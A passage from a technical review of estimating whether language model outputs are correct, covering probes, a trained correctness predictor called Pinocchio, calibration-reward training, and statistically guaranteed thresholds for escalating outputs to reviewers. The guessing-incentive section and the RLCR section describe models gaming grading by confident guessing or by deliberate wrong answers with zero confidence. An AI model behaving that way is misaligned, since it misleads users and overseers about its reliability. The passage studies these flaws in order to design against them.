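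However, the advantage over scores that need less computation is limited to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, Qwen2-7B's probability of "true" reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, against 0.91 to 0.97 for the nearest-average rule. The TruthfulQA comparison may also be unfair to semantic entropy, which normally scores a question by sampling the model's own answers and so offers little help in deciding which of two supplied answers is right. Cho and colleagues took all the answers from the datasets, while a checking loop has to judge what the model wrote. Tan and colleagues tested probes on models' own answers and found them worse at catching the errors that models repeat.

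Probes also transfer poorly to new datasets. After training on TruthfulQA alone, they averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth they scored below chance, although a new probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99. The information was present, but in a direction nearly unrelated to the one the original probes used. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but by at most 0.05 for the three GPT-2 models.

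Within one dataset, the choice of internal signal may matter less. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compares a probe on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with a probe on ordinary activations. The two probes averaged 0.867 and 0.868, respectively.

A developer can also train a predictor without grading answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, which can be calculated from the model's samples without knowing the right answers. Entropy was easier to predict than correctness, and the finished probe needs no further sampling. But a wrong answer that the model always repeats has zero entropy, so its training label is "certain".

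### A separate model that reads the answer

Customers of closed models need a predictor that works from text. Hayes and colleagues built one, called Pinocchio, by training a model on graded answers from several generators.

The main difficulty was finding enough mistakes, because strong models get most questions right on many well-known tests. The researchers looked for tests on which strong models answer 20% to 80% of questions correctly, and chose 20, covering mathematics, science, law, finance and other subjects. Eleven of them include images, which still cause many errors. Four strong models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three weaker ones (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B) answered the questions, producing 32,419 training examples. Answer-matching programs graded 15 of the tests, and GPT-5-mini graded the other five against written criteria. Refusals and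 empty answers counted as wrong. All answers to a given question went either into training or into the final test, so Pinocchio wasn't tested on questions it had seen in training.

Pinocchio itself is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the name of the test, the name of the generator, the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The model replies with a single token, "i" for no or "ii" for yes. The score comes from the logits of these two tokens:

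$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_{ii}}}$$

If the logit for "ii" is 2 higher than the logit for "i", the score is 0.88. Computing one score takes about a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters ranks answers about equally well. The amount of training data matters far more than the size of the predictor.

Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with other methods that need only one pass and no access to the generator's internals, using 1,953 held-out answers.

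| | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Length of the answer | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence and length, combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than the best alternative (0.863 against 0.649). Its ECE is worse than the combined score's, but Hayes and colleagues fitted that score to labelled answers from the same test set.

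Part of Pinocchio's lead comes from information that the other methods lacked. Its prompt names the test, and the generators' accuracy ranged from 17% on one test to 88% on another. Giving every answer the average accuracy for its test as a score would reach an AUROC of about 0.75, calculated from the published results. Without the names of the test and the generator, Pinocchio's AUROC falls to 0.813, and it can probably still recognise some tests from their questions. Within single tests, where average accuracy is no help, its AUROC averages 0.793. This still looks much better than the alternatives, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

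Hayes and colleagues also tested whether Pinocchio's score depends on the answer or only on the difficulty of the question. They used 397 questions that some generators had answered correctly and others incorrectly. Among answers to the same question, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.726, so the score does depend on the answer. This AUROC is lower than the overall one, but it is the relevant figure for a system that uses the score to choose among several attempts at one task. Adding or removing hedges such as "maybe" changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.02.

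Pinocchio works on generators whose answers were not in its training data, which is the most useful result for operators. Across 13 such models from eight organisations, its AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 on Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained. These results depended on including answers from weaker models in the training data. With answers from the four strong models alone, the average over 11 unseen models was only 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding those from the other two weaker models raised it to 0.814. The extra models added both more examples and more variety, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

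The probabilities transfer to new models less well than the ranking does. On four unseen open-weight models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.259. When Hayes and colleagues fitted a correction to 100 labelled answers per model, ECE fell to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression, a more flexible method. When they left whole subject areas out of the training, about 100 labels were again enough to correct the calibration, but the ranking got worse and the correction couldn't restore it.

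Pinocchio has other weaknesses that matter for a checking loop:

- **Scarce errors.** On tests where the generators were right at least 65% of the time, AUROC was 0.724, against 0.909 on tests of medium difficulty.
- **Steps in an argument.** When Hayes and colleagues asked it to judge single reasoning steps, AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. It can flag a solution as doubtful but can't find the faulty step.
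- **Very hard questions.** On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it gave more than half of the rare right answers a score below 0.2.
- **Plausible mistakes.** Of the 1,953 test answers, 48 were wrong despite a score above 0.9, often because the generator had misread an image and described it fluently.

In an experiment with the three weaker generators, people would still have to review 79% of the outputs to reach 95% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret, but it probably reflects a stricter standard than 95% accuracy across all outputs, such as 95% accuracy among the answers that nobody reviews. In the same experiment, the safest 34% to 43% of answers were 88% to 90% accurate, so if people reviewed the rest, at most 66% of outputs, and corrected every error, at most about 5% of all outputs would still be wrong. The generators were wrong about half the time on these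 difficult tests, so easier work would need less review.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training the generator to state accurate confidence would make an external predictor less necessary, but the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, which is more than zero however small *p* is. On 100 questions where its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that guesses gains about ten points and makes about 90 errors, yet it scores higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

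Most well-known tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent examples, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. Developers who select and train models for high scores on these tests therefore favor guessing.

Kalai and colleagues explain separately how the errors first arise. Some facts in a model's training text, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could replace those errors with "I don't know", but grading answers only as right or wrong discourages this.

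Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being correct earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds $k/(k+1)$. The United Nations University article *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* gives an example with a three-point penalty, where answering gains points on average only above 75% confidence. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proposes adding such rules to existing tests, because special tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

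The arithmetic gives the direction of the incentive but not the size of its effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the size. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. It rewarded only correctness. On six kinds of question outside the training data, the ECE of the model's stated confidence worsened from 0.40 to 0.46 and its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.50. On the training task, ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, probably because accuracy rose from 40% to 63% while the model stayed overconfident.

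### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani and colleagues' own method adds a Brier-score penalty to the reward. They call it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The average penalty is

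$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The model's choice of *c* affects only the last term, which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. Without the square, the penalty would be the plain distance between *c* and *z*, and these averages would be 0.48 and 0.40, so the model could lower its penalty by overstating its confidence.

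The penalty alone would create a different problem. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and pay nothing. The correctness term *z* prevents this, because the average total reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

An honest model earns $p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right is also the most profitable. A deliberate error earns zero.

Another common penalty, the logarithmic score, also rewards honest confidence but can't simply replace the squared term. It gives $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With the correctness term added, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated confidence scores $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem by fixing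 the answer first and rewarding only the confidence figure that follows.

### What calibration training achieves

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it once on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and once on mathematics. For HotpotQA, they removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. They also trained a probe and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier on answers from the model rewarded only for correctness. In the table, "New" is the average over other datasets.

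| Training data and method | ECE, same task | ECE, new | AUROC, same task | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA: separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: probe | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
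| Mathematics: separate classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On the training tasks, RLCR greatly reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. But after training on HotpotQA, its expected calibration error was 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on other questions. On mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did.

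The separate classifier's score fell to between 0.55 and 0.58 on new tasks, while Pinocchio, also a separate model, did well on tests left out of its training. The most likely reason is that Pinocchio was trained on more varied data, from seven generators and 20 tests, while the classifier's data came from one generator and one kind of task. Probes also transferred better after training on several datasets, so varied training data may matter more than the choice of method.

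Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested Rewarding Doubt on trivia questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. A probe was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019, but ranked answers slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.817. The benefit was again smaller on other kinds of questions. AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665 on medical exam questions and from 0.543 to 0.639 on common-sense questions, where ECE stayed near 0.29. The study included only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

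Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason why this training can stall. Before it begins, models state high confidence almost every time. In three open-weight models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at the high values. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence value *i*, the pressure on that value in each update is

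$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all values. A value that the model states once in 100 answers therefore gets very little pressure, even if it would earn a much higher reward. With eight attempts per question, as in their experiments, there is only about an 8% chance that the value appears at all.

The model can still reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence in most answers, for example from 0.95 to 0.80. This improves average calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones. As Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On finished benchmarks, the RLCR-trained model ranked answers better than the untrained one. The difference may arise because the training runs concentrated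 on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, where difficulty is less useful for predicting whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage before ordinary calibration training that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 is the success rate of 0.6. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns only the low confidence from wrong answers, not the faulty reasoning.

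| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.811 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.870 | 0.739 |

The extra stage helped all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. But even the best of them had an ECE of about 0.17 on other tasks, which is too large for an operator to take the stated figure literally. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on those tasks from 0.657 to 0.612.

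### The supply of graded answers

All these kinds of correctness training need many reliable grades, which are easy to get only for short answers. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted a trivia answer if enough of its words overlapped with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues could generate and grade 1.8 million answers because a program did most of the grading. No such program can grade a market analysis or a summary of legal documents. Pinocchio's standard setup also cuts every answer to 800 characters, which is enough for most of its test questions but not for a long report.

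For longer work, developers could use another language model as the grader, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest. The predictor would then learn to predict the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Cho and colleagues didn't extend their probes to freely written answers, partly because the choice of judge can considerably change how well a detector appears to work. Real outcomes, such as the production incidents that Meta's risk score is meant to predict, avoid this problem, but they are rare and can be used for training only after the damage has happened.

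## Deciding which outputs to accept and which to escalate

An uncertainty score has an effect only when a rule uses it to decide whether to accept an output or escalate it. The right decision depends on how much harm an error would cause, how many resources a review would take, and how good the reviewer is.

### The rule for one output

Suppose an output has probability *p* of being right. An error that gets through costs *M*, a review costs *R*, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of errors. If the loop accepts the output, the expected loss is $(1-p)M$. If it escalates, the operator pays *R* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is $R + (1-p)(1-r)M$. Escalation is cheaper when

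$$(1-p) \times r \times M > R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{R}{rM}$$

If an error costs $100 and a review costs $10, the cut-off is 1 − 10/100 = 0.90 with a perfect reviewer and 1 − 10/50 = 0.80 with a reviewer who catches half of the errors. The table also shows what a review is worth for an output that is 85% likely to be right.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Cut-off | Value of reviewing an output with *p* = 0.85 | Decision for that output |
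|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | $15.00 | Escalate |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | $7.50 | Accept |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | $3.00 | Accept |
| 0.1 | 0 | $1.50 | Accept |

Fewer outputs are therefore worth escalating when the reviewer is poor. At a catch rate of 10%, even an output that is certainly wrong isn't worth a $10 review. But the accepted outputs are no safer. Accepting the output in the table still carries an expected loss of $15, and if that is more than the output is worth, the operator needs a better reviewer or shouldn't use the model for the task.

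In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the cut-off for a perfect reviewer, 1 − *R*/*M*, and prove that a constant bias in the estimate of *p* always raises the expected cost. If every score is 0.15 too high, a nominal cut-off of 0.90 is effectively a cut-off of 0.75. An output with a true probability of 0.80 then scores 0.95, so the loop accepts it, which saves a $10 review but incurs an expected loss of $20.

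Reviewers can also turn right outputs into wrong ones. If they do this to a share *f* of the right outputs they see, and each such mistake costs *M* too, the condition becomes

$$(1-p)\,rM - p\,fM > R$$

With a reviewer who catches every error but spoils 5% of right outputs, the cut-off in the example falls from 0.90 to about 0.86.

### Coverage against error rate

Many operators can't quantify the harm an error would do, so they set a maximum error rate for accepted outputs and accept as many as that limit allows. Researchers call this selective prediction. A stricter limit reduces coverage, the share of outputs accepted, by an amount that depends on how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones.

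*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured this trade-off for models acting as judges. Each judge picked the better of two chatbot responses, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the human preference. The score was the average of the two probabilities the judge gave when asked twice, with the responses in opposite orders. For example, a judge that gives response A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first but 0.45 when it comes second gets a score of 0.70. The table shows coverage on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations.

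| Target error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 24.6% | 55.6% | 80.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 54.3% | 79.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

Both judges were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a 25% error target required almost no escalation. A 10% target meant rejecting nearly half of the larger judge's verdicts and three quarters of the smaller one's, and a 5% target meant rejecting almost all of them. The larger judge was only slightly more accurate (76.7% against 73.8%), but it ranked its verdicts better (AUROC of 0.744 against 0.685), and more than twice as many of them could be accepted at the 10% target. Harder material requires even more escalation. On Pinocchio, people would have had to review 79% of outputs to reach 95% accuracy.

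A target for the average error rate can lead to different decisions from the cost rule. Suppose 90 outputs are each 95% likely to be right and ten are each 60% likely. Accepting all 100 gives 8.5 expected errors, which meets a 10% target because the confident outputs bring down the average. But if an error costs $100, a review costs $10 and the reviewer is perfect, accepting any of the ten doubtful outputs has an expected loss of $40, so all ten should go to review. An operator who knows the costs should therefore apply the cost rule to each output and use the average only to report how the loop performs.

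### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The obvious threshold, the most permissive one that meets the target error rate on a labelled sample of outputs, misses the target about half the time. The sample's error rate at that threshold is just within the target, and the true error rate is about as likely to be above the sample's rate as below it.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, replace the observed error rate with a pessimistic estimate. They start with about 500 comparisons labelled by people and proceed in three steps:

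1. Take the strictest threshold and count the labelled verdicts it accepts and the errors among them.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with those counts.
3. If the bound is below the target, loosen the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

For instance, if a threshold accepts 100 labelled verdicts and five are wrong, the 90% upper bound on the error rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. With six wrong, it fails. More labels allow a smaller safety margin, so with 400 accepted verdicts, an observed error rate of nearly 8% would pass.

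The accepted verdicts are therefore guaranteed to agree with people at the target rate or better in at least 90% of calibrations. Jung and colleagues tested this guarantee on 1,000 random splits of the data. Their system starts with a small judge, Mistral-7B, and escalates a comparison to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 whenever the current judge's confidence is below its calibrated threshold. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

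| | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Runs that met the target | Chatbot answers, 85% target: coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, most permissive threshold that met the target on the labels | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, upper confidence bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

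The guarantee held in about 91% of runs, as designed, with roughly the same coverage as the naive method. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the chatbot verdicts. But the confidence score required prompting each judge five times with different examples of human preferences, which brought the cost of the whole system to 2.85 times that of asking GPT-4 once. With one prompt per judge, the cost fell to 0.66 times that of a single GPT-4 call, and coverage was still 60.9%. The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority of human raters, so it doesn't protect against errors that most raters share.

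Conformal prediction is a related family of methods that, in its standard form, produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The operator scores how badly the right answer to each labelled example fits the model's output, then finds the score that about 90% of the examples stay below. For a new question, the set includes every possible answer that scores no higher than that. The set then contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies that apply such methods to language models.

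SCOPE adapts the idea to accepting single verdicts, using a test that can be done by hand. With a 10% target error rate, each correct verdict a threshold accepts adds 0.1 to a total, and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The threshold passes if the total is at least 1, which is enough to cover the worst effect one new verdict could have. A threshold that accepts 100 labelled verdicts can therefore pass with up to nine errors, since 9.1 − 8.1 = 1.0. Jung and colleagues' test would allow only five.

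The difference comes from what each method guarantees. Badshah and colleagues control the error rate on average over many possible calibration samples, and their measured error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. A single calibration can easily give an error rate above 10%. An operator usually calibrates once and then relies on the result for months, so the stricter guarantee seems worth the lost coverage when errors are expensive.

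Both guarantees are averages over all inputs, so they may not hold for a particular kind of input. A loop with a 10% average error rate might be wrong 2% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. Ashby and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every input is impossible with a finite sample. An operator can calibrate separately for known groups, such as subjects or customers, but each group then has fewer labels.

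### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the new outputs are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling the new cases in among the labelled ones would make no systematic difference. Real workloads often violate this assumption. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) lists harder prompts, models from a family missing from the calibration data, and gradual drift as new models come out.

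A threshold can become unreliable even when the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new generator may write in a style that the judge scores differently, so that the same score corresponds to a different level of quality. An operator who upgrades the generator should therefore treat the old threshold as untested.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far guarantees weaken when test tasks differ from those used for calibration. Two small Qwen models chose among fixed options, with thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks such as sorting news by topic. The researchers then ran nine altered tests, three times each, with new subjects, different proportions of right answers, requests that fit none of the options, or reworded options. The table shows how many of the 27 runs exceeded a 10% target.

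| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, with a certified threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, with a certified threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Conformal set, accepted if it contains one option | 14 | 9 |

The two certified rules use the same kind of upper bound as Jung and colleagues, so the difference between them comes from the score. The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the two most likely, which probably helps the threshold carry over to tasks with more options. Another problem with the conformal sets is that their guarantee covers how often a set contains the right answer, not how often a set with a single answer is right. The 27 runs share many test items, so the counts are only a rough guide.

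A stricter target of 5% didn't solve the problem. Thresholds certified on familiar data alone then led the models to reject almost everything. On two of the unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial posts into 20, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no confidence threshold could have made the accepted decisions reliable. Saeed and colleagues found the fewest violations when they calibrated on two different groups of tasks and applied the stricter threshold everywhere, but they noticed this only after seeing the results.

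Milder changes can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Some conformal methods give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs, but these need an estimate of how the inputs have changed. Doing without exchangeability altogether is still an open problem, according to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026). In practice, an operator has to keep labelling a sample of current outputs, including accepted ones, because errors among those would otherwise go unseen.

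### A cheap judge that escalates to GPT-6

The reviewer in the cost rule can be a stronger model instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement in the most detail. JEV is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, without any text. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically answers in 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

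JEV does well when the verdict can be read directly from the text. It was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and answers with supporting evidence. Where a judge has to work something out, JEV was further behind, by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. JEV's confidence reflected much of this difference. When its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was 94.7% accurate and GPT-6 was 94.4% accurate on the same judgments. On the rest, JEV scored 67.7% and GPT-6 75.0%.

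JEV compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the system averages the probabilities. If the average is at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's answer, and its verdict is final. Li and colleagues chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs and froze it before testing on 1,610 others. They then ran the procedure live on two new workloads where JEV is weak, with 100 new labels and a separate threshold for each (0.95 and 0.99).

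| Pairs | JEV alone | Loop | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee, relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, difficult correctness (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both of these (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| New: PPE, science, mathematics, code and instructions (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
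| New: JudgeBench with answers by Claude (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Both new workloads (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the loop was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the fee. But 83% of those pairs come from RewardBench, where JEV needs little help. On the new workloads, the loop escalated 74% of pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the fee. It was also barely faster, with a typical wait of 1.87 seconds against GPT-6's 1.91. Savings on easy work are therefore a poor guide to how much the loop will save on harder work.

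A loop containing a weaker judge can beat the stronger judge alone because the stronger judge, GPT-6, misjudges some pairs that the weaker one, JEV, gets right. Across the study's 1,500 RewardBench pairs, GPT-6 was right on 54 that JEV got wrong and wrong on 60 that JEV got right, so sending every pair to GPT-6 would slightly lower accuracy. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and overturned nine of its 275 right verdicts. If the JudgeBench rates held at every level of confidence, it would be best to accept JEV's verdict when its confidence was above about 0.96, even if GPT-6 were free.

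The 0.9-point gain may be partly due to faulty labels. A person who couldn't see the labels or the models' verdicts examined 29 RewardBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed, and agreed with GPT-6 on 17, JEV on five and neither on seven. With better labels, the loop might only match GPT-6 or do slightly worse, though the savings would remain.

JEV's confidence is unreliable in two situations. The first is when the wrong response is written more elaborately than the right one. JEV's AUROC is then 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the styles match. At confidences between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 of these pairs, compared with 7 of 136 pairs with matched styles. A threshold of 0.99 would have restored GPT-6's accuracy, but only by escalating 76% of the pairs. The second situation is when JEV judges whether prose contains a hallucination without a reference text. It agreed with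 human labels only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498, about chance. GPT-5.4 was hardly better, at 56.0%, so escalating to a similar model wouldn't help. Escalation also can't correct an error that both judges make, however low JEV's confidence is.

### How many labels a safe threshold takes

The original threshold of 0.9 worked with GPT-6. In a pairing with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same 96 labels produced a threshold of 0.7, and the loop lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier pairs from other sources had the most influence on the threshold.

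Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing. Both look for the cheapest threshold that loses no more than two percentage points against the stronger judge. For each labelled item *i*, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the loop is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule requires the average $\bar{d}$ to be at least −0.02. The cautious rule requires the same of a lower confidence bound:

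$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and *n* is the number of labels. On the 100 labelled PPE pairs, for example, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, so it satisfied the simple rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, and the cautious rule moved to 0.95, which lost nothing.

In 2,000 simulated draws of labelled pairs, the simple rule chose, 40% to 50% of the time, a threshold that lost more than two points, and extra labels didn't help. The cautious rule reduced that rate to about 5% with 96 labels. With separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench, the rate was 0.6% with 96 labels and 0.1% with 192. About 100 labels per workload may therefore be enough, far fewer than the 500 that Jung and colleagues used. But the simulation drew its labels and test items from the same pool, so it didn't test what happens when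 inputs change later. The two-point tolerance is also relative to GPT-6, which was wrong on about 10% of the new pairs.

### Escalating to human moderators

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) factors the costs into the threshold for escalating cases to people. Most of the team works at Zefr, a company that moderates online content. A language model labels whether a text or video breaks a policy, and can also answer that the evidence or the policy is unclear. A small trained classifier uses these answers, the model's token probabilities and its stated confidence to predict whether the label is right. The two kinds of unclear answer also help with routing, since a hard case can go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy has to be fixed in the policy.

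The classifier ranked errors better than token probabilities did. On OpenAI's set of moderation texts, it raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.935. Escalations fell from 331 to 148, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for accepting every output. On a second set, of videos in 12 languages, GPT-4o-mini's reported cost fell from $37 to $22, but for three other models the classifier brought no gain over the best simple score.

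The costs reported by Bachar and colleagues overstate the savings because their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the cost of every review and every missed error, then subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches. But a caught error already lowers the total because it is not counted as a missed one.

The published figures are enough to correct the costs. Accepting every output would cost $127 for the test set's 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error, and a review costs 0.64 times as much, or about $0.54. GPT-4o-mini's 148 escalations must then have included about 100 of the errors. The reviews cost about $80 and the 50 missed errors about $42, for a total of roughly $123. The best simple score costs about $219 on the same basis. The classifier is still far better than the simple scores, but it saves only about 3% compared with never escalating. For the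 other six models tested on these texts, the corrected cost is about $128 to $164, so accepting everything would have been at least as cheap.

The double counting probably also led to too many reviews. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error and the reviewer is perfect, the cost rule escalates only outputs whose probability of being correct is below 0.36. The published formula, applied to a calibrated score, would put that cut-off at 0.68. The team chose thresholds near 0.5, so a lower threshold might have saved more.

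### Leaving the decision to the model

An agent often has to decide for itself, without an external rule, whether to act or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models make this decision sensibly. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

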